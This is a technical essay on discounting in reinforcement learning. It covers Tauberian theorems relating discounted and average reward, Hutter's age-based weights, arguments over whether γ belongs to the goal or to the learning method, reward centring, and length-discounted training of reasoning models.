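The rewards have to be bounded. For the stream 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the normalised discounted value is (1−γ)/(1+γ)², which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, but the average keeps swinging between about 1/2 and −1/2.

Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, state a stronger form of the theorem, which also covers bounded streams that have no average. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value can't swing outside the range of the average's swings, and it may swing much less. In Hutter's stream of runs that double in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on), the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3. The discounted value at step 1 also has no limit, but it only swings between about 0.497 and 0.503,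 so someone who calculated it for a few values of γ could easily think it converged to 1/2.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, construct a stream with a larger gap. The reward is 0 from step k! to step 2·k!, for every k, and 1 otherwise. By the end of a late run of 0s, about half of the steps so far have had reward 0, so the average falls to about 1/2 before it recovers. A discounter at step 1 gives a run from step L to step 2L a weight of about γ^L − γ^(2L), which is at most 1/4. The discounted value therefore never falls much below 3/4 when γ is close to 1.

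This can reverse a ranking. Many authors define gain as the lower limit of the average. By that definition the stream has a gain of 1/2, which is worse than a steady 0.6, but every sufficiently patient discounter prefers the stream.

Such streams don't affect the best achievable value in an MDP with finitely many states. Bishop and colleagues cite a proof that this value is the same whether it is measured by the upper or lower limit of the average or of the discounted value.

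### Growing old with fixed weights

Hutter studied the second version of the question in 2006. His agent gives each date t a fixed weight w(t), as under the age-based schemes. Constant-rate discounting is the case w(t) = γ^t. He made no assumption about the environment, but he assumed that the rewards are bounded and that the weights are positive, have a finite sum and never increase with t.

Let G(k) be the sum of the weights from step k onwards. The ratio G(k)/w(k), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, is the number of steps that the remaining weight would cover if every step counted as much as the present one. It is closely related to the effective horizon. He proved three theorems:

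1. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age and the average converges, then the value V(k) converges to the same number as k grows.
2. If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age and the value converges, then the average converges to the same number.
3. If both the average and the value converge, they are equal, however the quasi-horizon behaves.

| Weights | Quasi-horizon at step k | If the average converges, must the value? | If the value converges, must the average? |
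|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1/(1−γ) | No | Yes |
| Quadratic | k+1 | Yes | Yes |
| Power, 1/t^β | About k/(β−1) | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | About k·ln k | Yes | No |

The proof of the first theorem cuts the weights into horizontal slices. Since the weights never rise, the list from step k onwards is a stack of flat layers. Each layer covers the steps from k to some later step j and has height w(j) − w(j+1). The rewards in that layer add up to

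r(k) + … + r(j) = j·U(j) − (k−1)·U(k−1)

so the value at step k depends only on averages. Suppose that all the averages from step k−1 onwards lie within ε of some number a. Adding up the layers shows that V(k) differs from a by at most

[ 1 + 2·(k−1)·w(k)/G(k) ] · ε

The fraction in the bracket is roughly the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. With quadratic weights, the fraction is always below 1, so the error is less than 3ε and goes to zero as the averages converge. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 10 at step 1,000 and keeps growing. This agent puts nearly all its weight on the next few hundred rewards, which hardly affect an average over a million steps.

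For the second theorem, Hutter builds the average out of values. The calculation is simplest at a constant rate, where each reward follows from two successive values: V(t) = (1−γ)·r(t) + γ·V(t+1). Solving for r(t) and adding up the first m steps gives

U(m) = [ V(1) + … + V(m) ]/m + γ·[ V(1) − V(m+1) ] / [ (1−γ)·m ]

The last term shrinks to 0 as m grows. The average reward is therefore the long-run average of the values, and if the values converge, so does the average. For other weights, Hutter adds up multiples of the values at steps k to m, chosen so that every reward between those steps counts equally. These values also include rewards after step m, which he subtracts. This correction is about as large as the quasi-horizon divided by the number of steps in the sum, so it stays bounded if the quasi-horizon is at most proportional to age.

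The third theorem is a little harder to prove because a quasi-horizon can alternate between the two kinds of growth. For example, a designer could use constant-rate weights for a long stretch, then near-harmonic weights for a much longer one, and keep switching. Neither of the first two theorems covers such a list of weights. But its quasi-horizon is large compared with the agent's age at infinitely many ages, and the error bound from the first proof still holds at those ages. The values at those ages therefore approach the average, so if the values at all ages converge, they must converge to the average too.

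### Why horizons proportional to age are the boundary

In a reward stream made of runs of 1s and 0s, the average reward can converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1 only if each new run becomes short compared with the agent's age. Otherwise a single run can move the average noticeably. For the discounted value to converge, each run must become short compared with the agent's horizon. If the horizon is proportional to age, these requirements are the same.

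Three reward streams give examples from either side of the boundary. The first alternates between 1 and 0. The second alternates between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, with each run one step longer than the last: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on. In the third, each run is twice as long as the last.

| Stream | Average | Value at step 1 as γ approaches 1 | Value in old age, γ = 0.99 | Value in old age, quadratic | Value in old age, near-harmonic |
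|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1/2 | 1/2 | Swings between 0.4975 and 0.5025 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs one step longer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs twice as long | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0.497 and 0.503 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

The runs in the second stream eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives 99 per cent of its weight to the next 459 steps, so its value is at least 0.99 at the start of a run of 459 ones and at most 0.01 at the start of an equally long run of zeros. A quadratic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs, so the horizon covers more and more runs.

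With doubling runs, the quadratic agent's horizon covers only about one run at any age. A run that starts at step k contains half of the remaining weight, because G(2k) is half of G(k). The agent's value is exactly 2/3 at the start of every run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of every run of 0s. Under near-harmonic weights, a run that starts around step 1 million contains only about a twentieth of the remaining weight, and later runs contain a smaller share. An agent with these weights therefore averages over more and more runs, and its value approaches 1/2 even though the stream has no long-run average.

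Hutter shows that neither condition on the quasi-horizon can be relaxed. For any weights that never increase and that break the first condition, he constructs a reward stream whose average converges while its value doesn't. The stream has bursts of reward that take up half of the agent's remaining weight but a vanishing share of its lifetime. For γ = 0.99, each burst can be 69 ones, with bursts starting at steps 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. The average goes to 0, but the value returns to about 1/2 at the start of every burst. For weights that break the second condition, he uses rare runs of reward that last from some step k to step 2k. The average rises to at least 1/2 by the end of each run and falls to 1/4 or less before the next, while the value goes to 0.

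The weights must also never rise. If an agent gives weight only to even steps and all the rewards arrive on odd steps, its value is always 0, although the average may be 1/2. Making the weights change smoothly doesn't solve the problem. Hutter multiplies the weights 1/t² by 2 + cos(π√(2t)), a factor that rises and falls in ever longer waves, so that the ratio of successive weights still approaches 1. In the second stream above, the waves keep pace with the runs, and the weights are always higher during the 0s than during the 1s. The average is 1/2, but the value converges to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. (Hutter prints 1/2 − 1/π, which would be correct for the factor 1 + cos(π√(2t)).)

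### Equal measures and equal choices

These theorems relate two measures of the same reward stream, but an agent choosing a policy compares different streams. So two agents can agree on the limit of every stream and still choose different policies.

Suppose the robot must choose one of its two loops permanently, and its owner gives out the reward for each lap in equal parts over the next lap. The short loop then gives nothing for five steps and 1 at every step after that, while the long loop gives nothing for ten steps and 2 at every step after that. From step 11 onwards, the normalised value under any of the weights in Hutter's theorems is exactly 1 on the short loop and 2 on the long one, the same as the long-run averages. But at step 1, a robot that discounts at a constant rate values the short loop at γ⁵ and the long one at 2γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.8, these are 0.33 and 0.21, so it takes the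 short loop, while an average maximiser takes the long one. The theorem describes the value of a fixed reward stream as the agent's current step increases, but this robot chooses between streams at step 1.

In the original example, the robot with quadratic weights takes the short loop once and then the long loop for ever. This plan and taking the long loop from the start both have a long-run average reward of 2, and the robot's value approaches 2 under either. An average maximiser is therefore indifferent between them, but at step 1 the robot prefers to take the short loop first.

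The classical theorems about γ approaching 1 have the same limitation. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, points out that the limits of the average and discounted values must agree when the agent has no choices to make, but that Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin found a problem in 1992 in which the best average and the best discounted value approach different numbers. Oliu Barton and Vigeral describe a simpler version about a moving object that can choose its speed. Roughly translated into steps and rewards, the agent chooses a number L, walks for L steps without reward, receives 1 at each of the next L steps and gets nothing afterwards.

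Suppose an agent chooses a number L, walks for L steps without reward, then receives a reward of 1 on each of the next L steps and 0 afterwards. For any fixed L, the total reward is finite, so the long-run average is 0 and the normalised discounted value approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The two measures therefore agree on every stream the agent can choose. But an agent that maximises its average reward over a lifetime of m steps picks L = m/2 and averages 1/2. A discounting agent's value is γ^L − γ^(2L), which is highest when γ^L is 1/2, so it sets L equal to its effective horizon and gets 1/4. As m grows and γ approaches 1, these best values stay at 1/2 and 1/4. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the first agent walks for 500 steps before its first reward. With γ = 0.99, the discounting agent walks for 69.

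The two limits can differ even when the states fill a bounded region and the costs vary continuously. Shvartsman (2020) constructs a similar problem with these properties in *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control*.

The two can disagree because no single lifetime is long enough for every starting point. An agent that has just reached a rewarded stretch of L steps averages 1 over any lifetime up to L, although its long-run average is 0, and L can be arbitrarily large. Lehrer and Sorin proved that if the best averages converge uniformly, meaning that for any permitted error one lifetime is long enough from all starting states, then the best discounted values converge uniformly to the same limits. The converse also holds. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (Khlopin, 2016) extends the result to games between two opponents.

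Even when the best discounted and average values are equal, a single policy might not achieve both. *One simple remark concerning the uniform value* (2018) gives a condition under which one does. If a single policy is close to the best for every sufficiently long lifetime, and the best averages converge uniformly, then the same policy is close to the best for every γ sufficiently close to 1. The theorem also works in the other direction. The walking agent has no such policy, because it has to fix L before it starts, and any L becomes too short as the lifetime grows.

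Other kinds of patience can produce an even larger disagreement. In *On the limit values in dynamic optimization* (2011), Renault measures impatience by adding up the sizes of the changes in the normalised weights from each step to the next. This sum is 1−γ for a discounter and 1/n for a fixed lifetime of n steps. He notes that if there are finitely many states, the best values approach the same limit whenever this sum goes to 0, even if the weights sometimes rise. With infinitely many states, they may not. In one of his examples, the agent can begin a new walk at any time, and its best average approaches 1/2 as its lifetime grows. An agent that ignores the first K steps and counts the next K equally has a best value of 1 for every K, because it can do all its walking during the ignored steps.

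## Whether the discount belongs to the goal or to the learning method

The best discounted policy can differ from the policy with the best average reward, so a designer who sets γ has to know what it is for. On one view, γ is part of the goal and reflects how much less the owner values a reward that arrives a step later, or how likely the robot is to break down before then. On the other view, the owner wants the highest total or average reward, and γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, like its step size. With unlimited data and computing time, a designer who holds the first view would leave γ alone, while one who holds the second would raise it towards 1 or remove it.

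Researchers often move between treating the discount as part of the goal and treating it as part of the learning method. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that agents with neural networks generally perform more stably with a γ below 1, even if the objective has no discount. Schneckenreither complains that most authors leave γ out of their symbol for the optimal policy, as if the best policy for one discount factor were the best policy for the problem itself. Some designers set γ by a rule of thumb. *XQCfD* (2026), for instance, uses γ = 1 − 5/T for a task that lasts T steps, kept between 0.95 and 0.995. This rule gives a 500-step task γ = 0.99 regardless of what its rewards are or who wants them.

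### Ranking policies state by state

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that γ cannot define the goal of an agent whose task never ends, at least if the agent is too small to represent every policy. Their argument begins with the usual definition of an optimal policy:

1. A policy is optimal under discounting if its value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state.
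2. If the agent can follow any policy at all, a policy of this kind exists, by the Bellman equation.
3. In large problems the agent uses a neural network or some other compact formula instead of a table with an entry for each state. It can then follow only some policies, and usually the optimal one is not among them. It has to look for the best of those it can follow.
4. One of these policies may have a higher value in some states and a lower value in others than its rival. The definition doesn't rank the two, so "the best policy the agent can follow" may have no meaning.

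A robot that moves back and forth between two crossroads, P and Q, can run into this problem. Turning left at P gives a reward of 3 and turning right at Q gives 2, while the other two turns give 0. Whichever way the robot turns, it reaches the other crossroads one step later. A robot that stores a separate choice for each crossroads would turn left at P and right at Q. But suppose the crossroads look the same to the robot's camera, so that it must always turn left or always turn right. With γ = 0.5, the values are as follows.

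| Policy | Value at P | Value at Q | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Turning left is better from P and turning right is better from Q, so neither policy meets the definition of optimal. When γ is above 2/3, turning left is better from both. If the walk between the crossroads takes ten steps instead of one, γ must be above about 0.96 for turning left to be better from both.

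Average reward avoids the difficulty because it gives each policy one number. Total reward does the same in a task that ends, provided each attempt starts in the same way. Naik and colleagues therefore look for a single number that a discounting agent could maximise in a task that never ends.

### An average that does not depend on γ

An obvious candidate is the average of a policy's discounted values over all states, with each state weighted by the share of time the agent spends there under that policy. This average equals the gain multiplied by a constant that depends only on the discount factor.

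Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s. If someone starts the agent in a state drawn at random with these probabilities, the agent's next state has the same probabilities, and so does every state after that. The expected reward is therefore equal to the gain, g, at every step. The expected discounted value is

g + γ·g + γ²·g + … = g/(1−γ)

and it is also the average of the values V(s), weighted by d(s). Multiplying both by 1−γ gives

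(1−γ) · [ sum, over states s, of d(s)·V(s) ] = g

The right-hand side doesn't contain γ, so a designer who ranks policies by this average gets the ranking by gain, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. In the crossroads example, the robot spends half its time at each crossroads. The average value is 3 for always turning left and 2 for always turning right. Half of each is 1.5 and 1, the averages in the table.

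The argument holds for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum, even if the discount rate isn't constant. The normalised value is then a weighted average of expected rewards that all equal g, so it also equals g. An agent with a moving window or suitably adjusted hyperbolic weights would also maximise its gain if it ranked policies this way.

Not every discounting agent maximises average reward. The two-loop robot with γ = 0.7, for example, takes the short loop, which has the lower gain.

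| With γ = 0.7 | Short loop | Long loop |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1.44 | 0.83 |
| Average value over the states on the loop | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The identity concerns the second row, where the long loop is twice as good. The robot chooses by the first row, because it has a choice only at the start. The long loop's average is high because of the states near its end, where the value reaches 20.6. The robot can reach those states only by taking the long loop, but a greedy choice, which picks the action with the highest value in the present state, ignores the fact that the robot would later spend its time in better states. Common algorithms such as Q-learning choose greedily, so for them γ changes the problem the agent solves. Naik and colleagues make the same point with an agent that can get a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after five steps.

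The greedy choice can switch more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small problem in which the agent goes left for very low and very high γ and right in between. Rewards of 3, 0 and 16 on the left and 0, 16 and 0 on the right would have this effect. The left-hand stream is better when 3 + 16γ² exceeds 16γ, which is true below 0.25 and above 0.75. A designer who tries a few values of γ and sees the agent's behaviour stop changing may therefore still miss a switch at a higher γ.

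An algorithm could in principle estimate discounted values and then search for the policy with the highest average value, weighted by the share of time spent in each state. For that algorithm, γ would be only a tuning parameter, as Naik and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The algorithm would have to calculate how each change of policy alters those shares, a step that greedy methods avoid.

### Valuing a policy from where it starts

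A defender of discounting can reply that any two policies are comparable once the designer specifies a starting state, or a probability for each possible one, because each policy then has a single expected discounted value from the start. γ remains part of the goal because the ranking of policies depends on it. At γ = 0.5, a robot that starts at P should always turn left, and one that starts at Q should always turn right.

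Naik and colleagues answer that this gives too much importance to the beginning of a life that never ends. The agent may never return to its starting states, so they find it nonsensical to judge it by the short-term reward it could collect there. The robot that starts at Q, for example, turns right for ever and averages 1 instead of 1.5, for the sake of a reward of 2 on its first step. If it had started one step further on, at P, the same objective would have favoured the opposite policy. The designer could weight the states in some other way, but on their account this amounts to scoring the agent on a different MDP with a different start. They accept that some applications might need such a score, and regard it as an extension of the usual problem.

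Their answer is convincing if the owner cares equally about every step of an endless life, but some owners don't. An owner who can reinvest each reward at a high enough rate is better off with a reward of 2 at once, and would not call the first step unduly important. The answer also stops being convincing when the task keeps restarting. If someone returns the agent to the start with probability 1−γ after each step, its average reward equals the normalised discounted value from its starting states. The 2019 argument therefore shows that discounting fails as a goal for someone who already wants good performance at all times, but not that everyone should want that.

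In a continuing task with a neural network, designers who picked the discount factor γ for convenience can't defend the choice by saying that the discounted problem has a best policy. They have to either specify the starting states and explain why early rewards matter more, or treat γ as a tool for learning and judge it by the results.

### Learning better with a smaller γ

A small γ can be useful as a learning tool even to someone who cares about the distant future. Errors in an agent's model add up over the steps it looks ahead. If its estimate of the reward is too high by 0.1 at every step, the discounted value is too high by 10 when γ = 0.99, but by only 1 when γ = 0.9. A small γ also causes an error, because it ignores part of the future, but this error may be smaller than the one it avoids when the agent has little data.

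Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer recommended a lower discount factor in 2009 for planning with crude approximations. In 2015, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues suggested that an agent that learns a model from limited data should plan with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate it. They treated γ as a limit on how many different policies could be optimal. At γ = 0 the agent considers only immediate rewards, so errors about where its actions lead cannot change its plan. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and the agent is more likely to choose one that fits the noise in its data.

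Statisticians call a method regularisation if it restrains a learner from fitting such accidents, usually by adding a penalty for extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for some common algorithms a lower γ is exactly such a penalty. They started from temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm changes V(s) in proportion to the error r + γ·V(s′) − V(s). Let γₑ be the higher discount factor by which the owner will judge the estimate. The error can then be rewritten as

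(γ/γₑ) · [ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑ·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

Multiplying out the bracket gives back the original error. The first three terms in the bracket are the ordinary error for γₑ, with all rewards scaled up by the same factor. The last term pulls the estimate towards 0, more strongly for larger estimates. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards are 1.1 times their true size and the pull is a tenth of V(s). An algorithm that used γₑ, a slightly smaller step size and a penalty on the square of each estimate would make the same updates.

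The rewriting explains how a lower γ could help, but experiments are needed to find out when it does. Amit and colleagues first generated random MDPs on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one highly rewarding square. An agent that moved at random collected stretches of 50 steps, which the algorithm used to estimate values for γₑ = 0.99. On average over 1,000 such MDPs, a lower γ made the estimates significantly more accurate when there were few stretches to learn from. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent was slow to move around the whole grid, so that a short record represented the grid poorly.

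On this account, even coverage of the states should matter, because the algorithm applies the pull to a state only when it visits that state. But a standard penalty on the size of the estimates, with γ left at 0.99, benefited from even coverage in the same way and improved accuracy by about as much as lowering γ did. So on the grid, lowering γ had no special advantage over the standard penalty as a regulariser.

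In a second set of experiments, they trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm based on neural networks, for at most 200,000 steps. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and scored every finished policy by its total undiscounted reward on 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was about 0.99. With fewer steps, lower values were generally better, although the results varied widely between robots. Because the score was undiscounted, γ can't have been part of the goal, yet γ = 0.99 did better than values closer to 1. They recommend searching for the best γ for each task and amount of data.

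An agent that learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour can't try new actions to fill gaps in that record. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds this agent's loss by the sum of two terms. As γ falls, the term from errors in the data shrinks and the term from ignoring the future grows. If the record is small or misses important states, the data-error term is larger, so the best γ is lower.

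The 2022 paper also proves that a lower γ acts like pessimism about the environment. When rewards are never negative, this follows from treating γ as a chance of survival. Planning with γ = 0.9 when the owner's γₑ is 0.99 is the same as planning with 0.99 in a world where, at each step, the agent has about a one in eleven chance of entering a state that never gives any reward, which is the worst possible outcome. The agent therefore relies less on long plans, which is sensible if it has never seen most of their steps.

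More recent work has found the same trade-off in other settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a network to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search program while the program runs. Higher discount factors let the network plan further ahead but made learning less stable, and performance tended to get worse as γ rose. The most effective method kept γ at 0.99 and shifted the rewards by an adaptive amount. *AdaGamma* (2026) observes that most deep learning agents still use one fixed γ, and gives noisy or sparse data as a reason a high γ is hard to use. Its method lets the discount factor vary from state to state.

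### Subtracting the average reward

A high γ causes trouble partly because the agent has to learn the same large constant separately for each entry in its table. This constant, g/(1−γ), is the part of each value that comes from the gain, and it doesn't affect any choice because it is the same for every state. On the long loop with γ = 0.999, it is 2,000, and an error of 1 per cent in it would hide the starting state's bias of −9.

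In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) remove the constant by subtracting G, an estimate of the average reward, from every reward. They state that γ is a parameter of the algorithm and that the goal is average reward. Their version of Q-learning updates both its table and G with the same error as Differential Q-learning, the average-reward method, except that γ multiplies the largest Q in the new state. The two methods are identical when γ = 1, so raising γ to 1 gradually turns a discounted agent into an average-reward agent.

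They tested it on the task Wan and colleagues had used for the average-reward method, a queue with four kinds of customer. The table gives the size of the agent's learned values at the end of training, for the states it visited.

| Method | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.8 | 13 | 27 | 268 | 1,434 |
| With the average subtracted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

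The best possible average reward in this queue is about 2.7 per step, so with γ = 0.999 the constant alone should be about 2,700. Ordinary Q-learning's estimates had apparently moved only about halfway there when training stopped. Over 50 runs for each setting, its performance fell when γ was close to 1. The centred version matched or beat it at every γ, and for a wide range of settings it kept improving as γ rose to 1.

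Adding the same number to every reward should make no difference in a task that never ends, because it shifts every policy's average reward equally. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to the queue's rewards. Ordinary Q-learning learned at very different speeds in the five versions, while the centred version behaved much the same in all of them. They found similar patterns in three other tasks, including catching falling fruit and balancing a pendulum, and used neural networks in some of these. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centring with a range of deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games, and reported that it improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm.

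The estimate of the average reward, G, has to be fairly accurate, because any error in it adds a constant error to every value, equal to the error in G divided by 1−γ. In one test, the policy being evaluated had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent was following a different policy with an average of about 0.5. A running average of the rewards the agent received would settle near 0.5, which at γ = 0.99 leaves an error of 25 in every value. Updating G with the learning error instead brought G much closer to 0.25.

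The method also doesn't suit tasks that end. Suppose an agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, and subtracting it turns every reward into 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal quickly.

These results weaken one argument for a low γ. In a continuing task, some of the harm from a high γ comes from a constant that the algorithm can remove by centring, so a designer doesn't need to give later rewards less weight to avoid that part of the harm. Centring doesn't supply missing data, however, so a small or patchy record is still a reason to be cautious about a high γ.

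Naik and colleagues also suggest changing γ as the agent learns. The agent could use a low γ at first, or whenever its world changes, and a higher one once it can predict what will happen. It would not have to relearn its values after each change, because they now contain little besides the biases, which hardly depend on γ when it is close to 1. Hutter had warned against raising γ with age because the agent would abandon its earlier plans. That warning applies when γ is part of the agent's goal. If the goal is average reward throughout, an agent that drops a short-sighted plan once it has better estimates is correcting how it pursues that goal.

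### Reasoning models that prefer short answers

Language models that learn from checked answers start each attempt with a question from a fixed collection and stop when they have answered. The average discounted reward over the collection is therefore a single, well-defined score, even though a neural network can't represent every policy. The objection about endless lives doesn't apply because every attempt ends. Ayoub and colleagues use such a score, multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning, so a correct answer counts for slightly less when the reasoning is longer.

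A slight discount makes the model prefer the shortest of its equally accurate policies. To see why, suppose that a correct answer ends at step τ, so that its reward counts as γ^(τ−1). Writing ε for 1−γ, this is about 1 − ε·(τ−1) when ε is small. If the model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers end at step L on average, its expected score is

p · [ 1 − ε·(L−1) ] + (a remainder of at most H²·ε²/2)

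where H is the maximum length. As ε shrinks, the first thing that matters is p. Only between policies with the same p does the next term decide, and it favours the smaller L. The length of wrong answers doesn't appear, because a wrong answer earns 0 whenever it ends.

An example adapted from the paper compares three policies. The first guesses, stops at step 2 and is right nine times in ten. The second and third are always right and take either three or four steps. The probability of taking three steps is 0.8 for the second policy and 0.4 for the third.

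| Policy | Score with γ = 1 | With γ = 0.99 | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.810 |
| Always right, usually three steps | 1 | 0.978 | 0.794 |
| Always right, usually four steps | 1 | 0.974 | 0.761 |

Without a discount, the two accurate policies tie. With γ = 0.99 the shorter one scores highest, and with γ = 0.9 the guess does. Real answers take hundreds of tokens, so γ must be much closer to 1 to keep length from outweighing accuracy. By the formula above, a model that is right 91 per cent of the time in 218 tokens scores higher than one that is right 90 per cent of the time in 168 tokens only if γ is above about 0.9998.

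Ayoub and colleagues trained two open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH set. They ran each training setup three times and tested each resulting model ten times.

| Test and model | Correct, no discount | Correct, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
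| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 | −22% |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points in every row. This is partly because of how the team chose γ. They tried several values, kept those at which accuracy in training was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest answers. They also let the discounted models make more attempts where necessary, so that both versions trained on a similar amount of text. The result is good evidence that a suitable γ exists for these models, but a designer who picks one without such a search may do worse. When the team varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make it less accurate. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so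 the reduction in length may differ for current ones.

Accuracy also depends on which tokens are discounted. Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checking program needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

The discount in this training belongs partly to the goal and partly to the learning method. The owner wants shorter answers because every token takes time and money, so a preference for early success is part of the goal. But the team tuned γ as a setting of the learning method, moving it as far from 1 as they could without losing accuracy, rather than calculating it from the price of a token. An owner who knew what a token costs and what a correct answer is worth could set γ from those figures, and might then accept a small loss of accuracy in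 return for much shorter answers.

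## Whether one formula covers all the schemes, and all goals

Each scheme for weighting time has its own list of weights, but one formula can generate most of them if the discount factor may change from step to step. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives each transition its own factor, where a transition is a state, the agent's action there and the next state. If a history begins with transition x and continues with the history h, then

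U(x, then h) = r(x) + γ(x) · U(h)

where U is the value of a history, r(x) is the reward on the first transition and γ(x) is a number from 0 to 1. Writing γ₁ for the factor on the first transition, γ₂ for the factor on the second and so on, and applying the formula repeatedly, gives

U = r(1) + γ₁·r(2) + γ₁γ₂·r(3) + γ₁γ₂γ₃·r(4) + …

A reward's weight is therefore the product of all the factors on the way to it.

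### Recovering the schemes

| Scheme | Factor on the transition at step t | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | γ | Nothing extra |
| Task that ends | 1, but 0 on the transition that ends it | The ending |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before step m, 0 at step m | The date |
| Age-based | w(t+1)/w(t) | The date |
| Total or average reward | 1 | Nothing extra |

In the age-based row, w(t) is the fixed weight of date t. For quadratic weights, the factor is

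[ 1/((t+1)(t+2)) ] / [ 1/(t(t+1)) ] = t/(t+2)

which approaches 1 as the agent ages. (The earlier recursive equation for these weights had the factor k/(k+1) because it used normalised values.) Any agent that keeps its first list of weights for life fits the formula in the same way, provided that the weights never rise, since a rising weight would need a factor above 1.

A discount factor of 0 ends a task because it removes all later rewards from the sum. In White's example, a chain of three states, every step gives a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent steps right from the third state. That step has a factor of 0 and returns the agent to the first state for another attempt. All other steps have a factor of 1, so an agent that always steps right gets a total of −3 per attempt.

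The discount factor has to be set for each transition rather than each state. If arriving in the first state always had a factor of 0, an agent in the second state could end the task by stepping back, for a total reward of -1, instead of finishing it for -2. White found the same problem with a simulated taxi that had to pick up a passenger and deliver them elsewhere. When the factor was 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi kept returning there and never delivered anyone.

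Factors between 0 and 1 can partly separate two stages of a task. The taxi lost extra reward for each turn, and twice as much with a passenger. With a factor of 0 on the pickup, it avoided turns on the way to the passenger but then had to make more heavily penalised ones, for a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1, it took some account of the second stage and scored −7.7. A factor can also stand for the chance of surviving a particular transition, so the formula covers a risk of death that depends on what the agent does.

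If the discount factor is always 1, the total reward over an endless future may be infinite. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by comparing running totals. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is never lower. In the two-loop example, the short loop is ahead after five steps, but the long loop is always ahead from step 10 onwards.

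They prove that the policy with the higher gain always gets ahead for good. Each policy's average reward eventually stays closer to its own gain than to the other's, so the two averages can no longer cross. If two policies have equal gain, the one with the higher bias gets ahead for good, provided that each policy's running total of reward minus gain converges.

On the robot's loops these totals never settle, and the rule can fail to rank two policies:

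| Steps so far | Long loop for ever | Short loop once, then the long loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 25 | 40 | 45 |
| 30 | 60 | 45 |

The lead changes every five steps for ever. Bias, which averages the running totals, is 5 higher for the long loop. So the formula with a factor of 1 reproduces the ranking by gain, but not the whole ranking by bias.

### Why restarting weights do not fit

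Hyperbolic weights that restart at every decision do not fit the formula. With κ = 0.2 per day, an agent deciding on day 0 gives days 0, 1 and 2 weights of 1, 0.833 and 0.714. The factor between day 1 and day 2 is therefore 0.714/0.833, or 0.857. When day 1 arrives, the agent restarts the curve and uses 0.833 for that same transition, so the transition would need two different factors. Letting the agent observe the date doesn't help, because the factor depends on when the agent is deciding as well as on the date of the transition.

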